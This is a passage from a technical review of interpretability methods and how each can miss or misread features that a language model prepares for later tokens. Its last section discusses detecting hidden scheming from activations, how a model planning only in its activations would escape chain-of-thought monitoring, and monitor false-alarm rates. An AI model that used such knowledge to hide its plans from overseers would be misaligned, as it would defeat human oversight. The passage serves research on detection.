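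Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses on the text being tested. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence that language models contain backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter removes another component. The output then barely changes, even though the model had been using the removed component.

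### Probes

A linear probe recovers the sine equally well whether or not a flag appears later, because the vector at position $n$ is the same in both cases. The probe correctly shows that the vector contains the sine, but it can't show whether the network will use it.

Some accurate probes don't even establish that the information is there in a meaningful form, because a probe can learn its task from the training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags its selectivity. These are their results, in per cent, for the first layer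 of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest can memorise nearly any labels. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

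*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are a poor imitation of real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A probe's success at the control task therefore shows that it could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Barez and colleagues similarly interpret low selectivity as leaving open what the probe relied on.

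Memorisation can't explain the result in the sine task, because a linear probe can't compute the sine from the raw input. But the probe gives the same reading in the 90.4% of cases where the network never needs the sine. Selectivity is a check on the probe, so it doesn't show what the model does with the information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested more directly whether networks encode information they have no use for. They trained small pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one network, probe accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses.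 Guessing would give 50%.

Most of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings, the same comparison gave 63.1% and 63.8%. The networks encoded less about tense, but still about the same amount whether or not tense could have helped.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, always after the first letter. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but probes detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less accurately, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

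Training rewarded the network for computing the sine but never for keeping track of that stray "c". A probe can't distinguish a feature that never had a purpose from one that has a purpose but isn't needed in a particular text.

### The logit lens

Because the logit lens applies the output stage early, it turns everything it finds into a guess about the current output. In the sine network, the output stage is a linear map, so the lens computes

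$$\hat{y} = u \cdot r + c$$

where $r$ is the residual stream and $u$ and $c$ are learned. If the sine lies along a direction $s$ with $u \cdot s = 0$, the lens shows no trace of it, however large it is. Wu and colleagues found roughly this in the final vector, where the leftover sine occupies a direction that the output stage discards. If $s$ overlapped with $u$ at an earlier layer, the lens would instead add the sine to its guess about the current output, which it has nothing to do with.

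Language models present the same difficulty. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break might appear in the lens as a candidate for the first word of the line, even though the model computed it for a later position. It might also not appear at all, if the model stores the word in a form that only later layers convert into an output.

Jacopin encountered this limitation when searching for rhyme features in small open models. At several positions in each prompt, Jacopin classified every active transcoder feature by the words its output direction most promotes. A feature counted as a possible plan if at least two of its top 20 words belonged to the coming rhyme, or if its direction was close to that of the target word. In Gemma 2 2B, none of the features active at line breaks and 0.28% of those active in the middle of lines met this standard. In Llama 3.2 1B, 1.02% met it at line breaks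 and 2.06% in the middle of lines.

This is good evidence that features for saying a rhyming word aren't concentrated at the line break in these models, but weaker evidence that there is no plan there. As Jacopin acknowledges, a plan might consist of features that don't directly promote the rhyming word.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features by minimising an objective such as

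$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $D$ the dictionary, $z$ the feature strengths and $\lambda$ the penalty for using many features at once. Transcoders have a similar objective. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, train theirs on such a combination of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty.

The objective doesn't depend on what the network later does with $h$. Leaving the sine out of the dictionary would worsen the reconstruction equally whether or not a flag came up later, so training favors including it as strongly when the network needs it 9.6% of the time as when the network always needs it. An active feature therefore shows that the network computed something, but not that anything used it. Conversely, a dictionary may omit a direction to which the model's output is very sensitive if activations hardly vary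 along it, because omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error.

Jermyn and colleagues also describe a multi-token transcoder, whose features can move from one position to another using the model's own attention patterns. This could help separate features that are used at later positions from those that aren't, though perhaps not in the sine task. As Wu and colleagues write out the pre-caching algorithm, attention in layer 2 fetches the ten stored sines at every position, and the MLP then multiplies their sum by the flag. If the network follows this algorithm literally, the sine reaches all ten later positions, but in most sequences it isn't used at any of them. So evidence that attention has moved a feature doesn't show that the feature affected any output.

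### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph does account for effects on the output, but only on the one output a researcher has chosen. The sine at position $n$ won't appear in a graph for the network's output at $n$, because it contributes nothing to that output. It will appear in a graph for position $n+4$ only if the flag comes up there, in which case it is one of the ten main contributors. All of these graphs would be correct, but someone who saw only the ones without the sine would not learn that the network computes it.

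The same is true of the carrot couplet, where a graph that started from "His" instead of "rabbit" would probably not have included the rhyme features.

Graphs also leave out part of the computation that did reach the chosen output. The usual method holds the attention weights fixed, which makes a head's output linear in the values it reads, so one can divide that output among the features at earlier positions. But a feature can also affect the output by changing the weights. If a feature at position $s$ affects only the key there, it changes how much later positions attend to $s$ but not the information they retrieve from it. A graph built with fixed weights has no connection for this effect, so a feature that the model relies on can look unused.

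Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to decide which answer to attend to. A graph with fixed attention shows the model copying that answer but not how it made the decision. This problem especially affects speculative features, because they are useful only if a later position attends to them at the right moment. In Qwen3's rhyme circuit, for example, features near the end of the second line direct attention to the end of the first. Fixed attention weights can show which sound the model retrieved, but not why it retrieved the sound at that point.

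*DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, has the same limitation and says that circuit tracing in language models shares it. *DifFRACT* also analyses only some of the generator's layers, so its graphs can miss features whose effects appear only in later layers.

Researchers have begun to fill this gap. The score that makes position $t$ attend to position $s$ is, before scaling, a product of the two residual streams and the query and key matrices:

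$$q_t \cdot k_s = r_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, r_s$$

If $r_t$ and $r_s$ are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A large term identifies a pair that made $t$ attend to $s$. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through these interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes another way to decompose the scores. Graphs that hold attention fixed can therefore be extended with these interactions, but most of the published evidence on planning in language models doesn't yet include them.

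### Patching can open an unused path

A successful activation patch does not always prove that the model uses what the researcher replaced, even though patching changes the model. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can be misleading in this way when it replaces a single direction instead of a whole vector.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. Given an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

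$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first contains the same information but is disconnected because the output ignores it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero on real inputs.

Suppose we patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the disconnected unit and the dormant one. We run the network on $x = 1$, but set its component along $v$ to the value it would have for $x = 5$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as we would expect if $v$ carried the input to the output. But patching either unit alone has no effect, because the output ignores the first and the second is zero in both runs. Patching along $v$ works because the difference in the first unit between the runs moves the second away from zero.

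A feature that is present but unused can act as the disconnected unit. It differs between two inputs and has no effect of its own, but it can make a patch succeed if the patched direction also includes a dormant component. An automated search for directions that change the output may well find such a combination.

Makelov and colleagues report a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob met for lunch, and Bob gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record which name is repeated, and that heads in later layers use this record. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little, but Makelov and colleagues searched it for a direction that would carry the record. They also searched for one in the residual stream. The middle column below shows how much the model's preference for the correct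 name fell. A value above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

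Replacing one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than replacing the entire MLP, but removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from its output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information over many units. They also show that the test is too strict. In the three-unit network, even the third unit fails the test, although it carries the signal. That unit's direction also has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by two and lowering $h_2$ by one leaves the output unchanged. Without this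 part, patching from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8. An effect can therefore shrink sharply in the test even when the model uses the direction.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, and a preference can fall by half without changing any. For example, if the model gives one answer a probability of 0.505, lowering it to 0.5025 roughly halves the preference. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that accounts for half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer by itself.

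The reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues is convincing about the test and about the small practical effect, but they don't dispute that the MLP contributes little in an ordinary run. In their replication, patching the MLP changed about 4% of answers, while patching the residual stream changed 70%, and they conclude that the MLP contains hardly any of the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues note that one could also describe the MLP as containing two useful directions whose effects normally cancel. Under either description, a patch along one direction can have an effect that the layer as a whole doesn't normally have. Even if that effect counts as a discovery about the network, it isn't evidence that the network uses the feature on ordinary text.

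Whole-vector patches, such as those at the line break in the rhyme experiments, are much less vulnerable. They insert a vector the model produced, so any dormant direction has a value it takes in a real run. This is why patching the whole MLP had no comparable effect in GPT-2.

### Steering with silent features

Steering depends even less than patching on what the model has computed, because a researcher can add a direction that the model hasn't activated at all. Jacopin found that this had happened in an attempt to reproduce the Haiku experiment. The attempt covered seven combinations of a small open model, a transcoder and a rhyme. For each, Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, added one for a different word, and looked for the position where this worked best.

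At the last token of the prompt, which was the most effective position in six combinations and next to it in the seventh, all the steering features were silent. Suppressing a silent feature removes nothing. Setting the old features to $-s$ and the new one to $+s$ simply gives

$$h' = h - s \sum_k d_k^{\text{old}} + s\, d^{\text{new}}$$

where each $d$ is a direction that a feature writes. The experiment shows how the model responds to this change. It can't show what the old features were doing, because they weren't active. In Haiku, by contrast, the "rabbit" features were active at the line break when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them.

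An earlier version of the analysis hid the problem because its code read the transcoder's features from the residual stream after the MLP, although the transcoder had been trained on the stream before it. This made three rhyme features in Gemma appear active, with strengths of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. When the code read from the correct place, all three were exactly zero. The error didn't change the steering results, because steering uses only the directions that features write, not the part of the transcoder that detects them.

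The size of the effect is also weak evidence of how much a model uses a feature. At best, steering multiplied the probability of the new word by about ten million in Gemma 2 2B, but by only 3.8 in one of the Qwen3 combinations. Jacopin attributes this range to the transcoders. The evidence doesn't fully separate their effect from that of the models, because the Gemma and Llama transcoders came from one source and the Qwen3 transcoders from another, and Jacopin never tried both kinds on the same model.

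Results for a single model do show how much the choice of tools matters. In Qwen3 0.6B, with the same transcoder and prompt, replacing one added feature with another raised the best ratio from 3.5 to 33,860. The new word's probability still reached only 0.009, because it had started below one in a million. The best steering strength also varied from 1 to 25 across the combinations. A researcher who tested one feature at one strength could have reported anything from no effect to a large one, depending on which they chose.

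Jacopin also tested where steering works by adding ten random transcoder features to each of three models, one at a time, and measuring the probability of the word each feature most promotes. That probability peaked at the last token for all ten features in Gemma, nine in Llama and six in Qwen3, and had no peak for the rest. No random feature raised its word's probability above 0.003, whereas the chosen rhyme features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. The size of the effect in those two models therefore depends on which feature is added, even though the location of the peak doesn't.

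## How should such features be tested and counted?

Whether an explanation should mention an unused feature depends on what is being explained. An explanation of why a network produced a particular output can omit the feature, but an explanation of what the network would do with other texts has to include it, and an explanation of why the network computes the feature at all has to cover training. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting separately whether a feature is present, whether the model uses it for the next token, whether the model uses it later in the same text, and whether the model would use it in a different text.

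### What belongs in an explanation

The argument for leaving out unused features is that an explanation of an output should contain only its causes. If no flag appears in the ten positions after $x_n$ in the sine task, mentioning $\sin(10x_n)$ only makes the explanation longer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical version of this argument for networks in which inactive circuits still add a little noise to the output. Leaving those circuits out makes a description slightly less faithful but much shorter, and it still predicts the network's behaviour in almost every case that matters.

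An explanation of this kind may not extend to other texts. If the flag had come up at the next position, the network would have needed the sine, and an explanation that omitted it would have given the wrong answer. Similarly, one can explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its couplet with "rabbit" without mentioning the "habit" features, but one needs them to predict that Haiku will write "habit" when a researcher suppresses "rabbit".

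This is the best argument for keeping unused features, since we usually want to know what a network would do as well as what it did. But almost every feature matters in some text, so an explanation that kept all of them would describe the entire network. Anyone who keeps unused features therefore has to state which texts the explanation covers, such as all rhyming couplets.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. One explains each text using only the components it needs, then merges the explanations. If $S_1$ is the set of components needed for text $x_1$ and $S_2$ the set needed for $x_2$, the merged set should still work for both:

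$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the network's output on $x$ with only the components in $S$. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate component for every text that simply reproduces the right output. The result would be a lookup table, which would reveal nothing about how the network works. With it, one can leave the sine out of the explanation of a sequence that doesn't need it and still have it in the explanation of the network.

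Rofin and colleagues take a developmental view, explaining a feature by the gradients that produced it. They call the usual approach teleological because it explains a feature by its role in the finished network. Their approach works best for a feature with no such role, such as one that represents an Othello disc that never affects any prediction in a particular game.

The developmental account requires a second training run, and it can't predict behaviour on its own, because two networks with identical weights behave identically however they got those weights. $Q(w)$ is a substitute that takes less compute, but it covers only the last stage of training, and its derivation assumes that the model already predicts the data perfectly.

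The developmental view therefore applies to a different question from the other two. The better default for predicting what a network will do is to keep unused features and state the range of texts tested.

### Four labels

Published methods can test for each of the four things worth reporting about a feature. Several of these labels can apply to the same feature.

| Label | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
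| Present | Train a probe, with controls | Labelled examples |
| Used now | Remove the feature and score the next token | One extra run per text |
| Used later in this text | Remove the feature and score later tokens over a stated horizon | One extra run per text, which must reach the point of use |
| Usable in other texts | Remove the feature in texts chosen so that the model needs it | A hypothesis about what the feature is for |

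A probe is most convincing when it can't compute the property by itself, as in Wu and colleagues' sine task. With natural text, researchers have to rely on comparisons, such as Ma and Rui's word-frequency baseline, or a probe trained on random labels or on an untrained network.

For the two kinds of use within a text, let $d_j$ again be the change in the prediction of token $j$ when we remove the feature at position $i$. The effects now and later are

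$$E_{\text{now}} = d_{i+1}, \qquad E_{\text{later}} = \sum_{j=i+2}^{i+H} d_j$$

where $H$ is the horizon. $Q(w)$ is the second divided by the first. Reporting both numbers shows whether a high ratio comes from a tiny denominator. One also has to choose how large an effect counts as use. Rofin and colleagues set the threshold at an average total effect of 0.05 over their ten-token window.

A test of whether later positions use a feature should keep the text the same with and without it. If the model generates its own text, removing the feature may change the next word, and that word may change every later prediction even if no later position used the feature. When the text is fixed, removing the feature can affect later predictions only through attention. Letting the model generate text can still show whether the feature changes its output, but that is a separate experiment.

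A longer horizon needs little extra computation, since a transformer predicts at all positions in one run. However, small disturbances add up over many tokens, so any baseline should use the same horizon. The horizon also has to suit the feature. Ten tokens would often be enough to reach the rhyme in a couplet, but not the end of a long class definition.

Testing whether a feature is usable in other texts is harder, because most texts may not need it. If a random text needs the feature with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ texts does is

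$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

The sine is needed in a fraction $q = 0.096$ of sequences, so a sample of 30 has a 95% chance of including at least one in which it is needed. For a feature needed in one text in a thousand, the sample must be about 3,000. Rofin and colleagues chose texts in which the feature is most active, which ensures that the feature is present but not that the model needs it.

One efficient design would be to write two continuations of the same opening, only one of which needs the feature. For example, one could complete a couplet while the other turned to prose. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations in a language model, so the feature would have the same value in both texts. If removing it disrupted the couplet but not the prose, the difference would have to come from how later positions use it.

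This design works only if the researcher has a good idea of what the feature is for. A negative result is also weak evidence, because the texts tested may not have included a text in which the feature is used. "No use found in these texts" is therefore a more accurate label than "unused".

The labels make some earlier results easier to compare. In a sequence without a flag, the sine is present, and it is usable in other texts. Haiku's "rabbit" feature is present at the line break and used later. In Qwen3-32B, the rhyme is present at the line break, but patching showed that the model makes almost no use of it there.

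### How large an effect has to be

Reporting an effect only as a ratio can make a negligible effect look important. In one combination of model and transcoder that Jacopin tested, steering made the target word 157 times as likely, but its probability was still below five in a million. Jacopin therefore classifies effects by the target word's probability after steering. An effect is behavioural if that probability is at least 0.1, marginal if it is between 0.001 and 0.1, and visible only in the model's internal scores if it is lower. Steering had a behavioural effect in only two of the seven combinations, and in four its effect fell into the lowest class.

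These thresholds suit experiments that try to make a model write a particular word. They are less suitable for removal experiments, where a final probability of 0.5 understates the effect if the probability started at 0.9. For removal, researchers should report the probability before and after.

Tests with random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all. Jacopin used ten random directions with the same length as the real direction, alongside random transcoder features. In one Qwen3 combination, the chosen feature gave its word only four times the probability that the best random feature gave its own word. Jacopin did not count this as evidence that the particular feature mattered.

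Another control is to repeat the experiment on a network that has learned nothing. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest steering ratio fell from almost ten million to 3.5 with random weights, and to 99 with the trained weights shuffled. The effect therefore depends on what the model learned, but this control can't show that the model normally uses the feature.

Replacements should also be as natural as possible. Setting a feature to zero may put the network into a state that no real text produces, and the output may then change because of that state rather than because the feature is missing. Minimal pairs, like Ma and Rui's first lines that differ only in their last word, largely avoid this problem because each replacement is a vector the model has produced.

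Lines from the same pair tend to have similar results, so a test that uses only a few pairs gives a less certain result than one with the same number of independent lines. The 63% that Ma and Rui measured at the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, for example, comes from 20 lines for each of five pairs. Treating the 100 lines as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 72%. Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs instead and got 48% to 78%.

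Most of these checks need only modest resources. Jacopin ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card, though with small models and with transcoders trained by others. Ma and Rui report that patching needs far less data than steering, and they describe training transcoders as effectively a second training run.

### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

Researchers can also build a test of use into the method that finds the features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, whether or not they affect anything. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers and train the autoencoder to preserve the output:

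$$\text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_k |z_k|$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's predictions before and after the insertion, $z_k$ are the feature strengths and $\phi$ is the penalty for using them. In GPT-2 Small, this method needed about 28 active features per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary autoencoder that raised the model's loss by the same amount. Training took two to three and a half times as long.

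This method can keep a speculative feature, because removing the feature worsens predictions in texts that need it. But it has to pay the penalty in every text. The autoencoder can't see later tokens, so it can't switch the feature off when nothing will use it. Suppose a feature has strength $z$, a later position needs it with probability $q$, and leaving it out then raises the divergence by $\Delta$. Training favours keeping it only if, roughly,

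$$q\,\Delta > \phi z$$

A feature that matters greatly but rarely may therefore disappear from the dictionary.

One of the autoencoders that Braun and colleagues trained mostly ignored the direction along which activations in layer 10 vary most. Their ordinary autoencoder reproduced this direction accurately and had hundreds of features pointing partly away from it. To test whether the model uses the direction, they replaced its value at every position except the first with a value from another text. This changed the model's predictions by a divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions.

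The model clearly makes little use of this direction in ordinary web text. But an average divergence of 0.01 could come from a divergence of 1 at one position in a hundred, so the direction could still be important occasionally.

The new autoencoder can also introduce features that the original model doesn't have, because it only has to preserve the output and might do so by sending different information through the later layers. The version that ignored the direction in layer 10 reduces this risk by also learning to reproduce the activations in later layers. This should make it more likely to keep a speculative feature that attention copies to other positions, even if the feature never affects an output there.

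### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define how important a subcomponent is for a given input by how far one can remove it without changing the output. If its importance is $g$, between 0 and 1, one should be able to multiply it by any

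$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and get the same output. A subcomponent with $g = 0$ can be absent, present or anything in between, while one with $g = 1$ has to stay. The requirement covers every combination of removals. If either of two subcomponents can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing but removing both does, so the method can't correctly label both as unimportant.

Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so a second network learns to predict $g$. That network's inputs determine how the method treats speculative features. In the 2025 version, which the paper tested only on toy models, the prediction for each subcomponent depends only on how active that subcomponent is. In the sine task, the network would have to give the weights that compute the sine the same importance whether or not a flag appears later.

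The 2026 version scores the output at every position and predicts importance with a network that reads the text in both directions. The weights that compute the sine at position $n$ should therefore count as important when a later flag makes the sine necessary, and unimportant otherwise. They should remain in the decomposition either way, because some sequences need them. The method also reports how active each subcomponent is, so it distinguishes whether a feature is present from whether it is used.

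By default, these importances don't distinguish between use for the next token and use for later ones. But researchers can recalculate them for one chosen prediction, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown." Doing this once for the next token and again for a later one would separate the two uses.

The same example shows why many combinations of removals should be tested. The model gave "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would produce this word and found a set of six, which raised the probability to 90%. But when an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to remove, and by how much, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that guarded against such removals kept 150 subcomponents. The six promote "her" but don't suppress the computations that would lead to other words.

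This decomposition is still approximate. It covers a language model with 67 million parameters and uses an average of 205 subcomponents per position, out of roughly 10,000 that are ever important. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. An optimiser with enough steps could also change the output drastically by removing only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method should be more robust to this, though not completely, because an unrestricted optimiser could exploit harmless noise.

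The method also groups subcomponents into larger mechanisms, based on which ones are important at the same position. It could therefore split a mechanism that computes a speculative feature at one position and uses it at another.

### Describing features by their effects

A simpler way to account for how a feature is used is to name it after its effect on the output instead of the texts that activate it. The name then depends on how far ahead one looks. Jacopin's descriptions cover only the words a feature directly promotes. When Rofin and colleagues steered Gemma 2, they examined 64 samples of 20 tokens for each feature, so they could also detect effects on the broader character of the text.

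Neither description shows when the model normally uses the feature. A good description of a speculative feature would need to cover the texts that activate it, the later texts that make it necessary, and what goes wrong there without it.

### Training models not to prepare

Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by training models myopically, so that everything a model computes at a position serves the next token. They argue that this may make the model's computations easier to understand. Their multiplication experiments suggest that a myopic model may also be unable to use filler tokens for hidden intermediate steps.

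The proposal would remove only one source of speculative features. Myopic training leaves circuit sharing in place, and later positions can still read whatever earlier ones computed for their own predictions. Researchers would know that training had not rewarded the model for computing features for later positions, but they would still have to remove features and measure the effects to find out what later positions use.

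Myopic training also reduces accuracy, apparently more in larger models, and prevents a model from learning some circuits, such as the one for Conditioned Majority. This would matter less when the intermediate result is also useful at the position where it is computed. For instance, a record of the preceding token often helps predict the next one in ordinary text, so a myopic language model might still learn induction heads.

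Later training could undo some of the benefit, because developers often use reinforcement learning to reward a model for a whole answer. Such a reward would favour early words that lead to a good ending, so it would not be myopic even if the gradients that pass through attention were blocked.

Wu and colleagues also suggest switching to a locally myopic model near the end of a text, where few later positions remain to prepare for. This model would still read activations from the ordinary model, including any speculative features, so it would do little to help interpretability.

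Myopic models are more useful for comparison with ordinary models than as replacements for them. If a probe can read a property from an ordinary model but not from a myopic one trained on the same data, the ordinary model probably learned to compute it for use at later positions. Rofin and colleagues made this comparison for grammatical features and found little difference. The same experiment with rhyme could test whether an ordinary model learns to represent the rhyme at the line break for use at the end of the next line, provided that the myopic model could still learn to write couplets.

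## What does this mean for detecting hidden planning?

If a language model plans something harmful without writing the plan down, its activations might reveal the plan before the model acts. Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. Researchers have induced scheming in experiments and caught it by reading the models' written reasoning, but this method would fail with a model that planned only in its activations.

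A detector that reads activations can raise false alarms, because a model can represent a harmful outcome that it will never bring about. The detector can also miss a real plan if the model stores the plan in an unexpected place or forms it only at the last moment.

### Why most alarms could be false

A model may represent an outcome because it is predicting what a character in a text will do, comparing several options or preparing to refuse a request. In the carrot couplet, for example, a detector for "habit" would have raised a false alarm at the line break, because Claude 3.5 Haiku then wrote "rabbit".

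False alarms are a bigger problem when real cases are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 response in 1,000 acts on a harmful plan. A detector that reads activations catches 90% of these responses but also flags 5% of the others. A slower causal test removes the suspected plan and checks whether the harmful action becomes less likely. It catches only 60% of the harmful responses but flags just 0.1% of the others. With 100,000 responses, the results would be:

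| | Detector | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless responses flagged, out of 99,900 | 4,995 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 38% |

If $p$ is the share of responses that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that a method catches and $f$ the share of harmless responses it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

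If one response in 1,000 is harmful ($p = 0.001$), even a detector that caught every harmful response would need a false positive rate $f$ of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real.

One could also run the causal test only on the 5,085 responses that the detector flags, which would avoid about 95% of the causal tests. If the two methods' errors were independent, 54 real alarms and about 5 false ones would remain. This estimate is optimistic because the methods would probably share some errors.

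Long responses give a detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1 token in 1,000, and these errors are independent, checking 50 tokens produces a false alarm in $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$ of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 tokens per transcript for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the concept of a test was present because it was the topic.

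The timing of a signal can help researchers interpret it. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Written explanations of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported this by tracing the answer to a result the model had computed while reading the question. A detector that searched for "deception" and ignored timing could easily have reported a plan.

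### Predicting a response before it begins

Some researchers treat successful prediction as evidence of planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict properties of a response from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. The properties were the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

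The probes beat the baselines on all six properties. They also worked on datasets they were not trained on, though less well. Within each model family, larger models' responses were more predictable. For the two properties that Dong and colleagues tracked through the response, accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

A model couldn't sensibly plan some of these properties. A probe might predict that an answer will be wrong by detecting that the question is hard, but this wouldn't mean the model planned to be wrong. Similarly, a probe might predict a long response from a request for a detailed essay, before the model has worked out what to write.

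Hanna and Ameisen objected directly to this work with their patching experiment on animal stories. Their probes were about as accurate as the original ones on Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used. But when they patched the end of the prompt, where they had probed for the animal, the animal in the story usually didn't change.

The objection is strong for that position but doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere. The replacement left the activations at earlier tokens intact, including those for the story's opening sentence, and the model could still attend to them. The replacement also affected Llama 3 8B more than the other models. The simplest explanation is still that the opening makes some animals more likely than others and that the model chooses one later.

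### Answers that precede the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. People who monitor these models want to know whether the chain of thought produces the answer or merely justifies one the model already had.

*MicroLens* (2026) gives a simple example with Gemma-3-4B, a non-reasoning model prompted to think step by step. At the question mark, the logit lens ranked the answer, "Canberra", first from layer 27 of 34 onward. The model had not yet written any reasoning, including the intermediate step "Australia".

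*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). It compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: reading the activations with a probe, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

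On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the written reasoning indicated a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed over the response. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

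The text reader was at a disadvantage on easy questions because its instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself. Any capable model could probably guess DeepSeek-R1's answer to an easy question without seeing its activations or reasoning. The forced answers are more informative because they show that DeepSeek-R1 could already answer the question, but they don't show that it would have kept its answer despite a good reason to change it.

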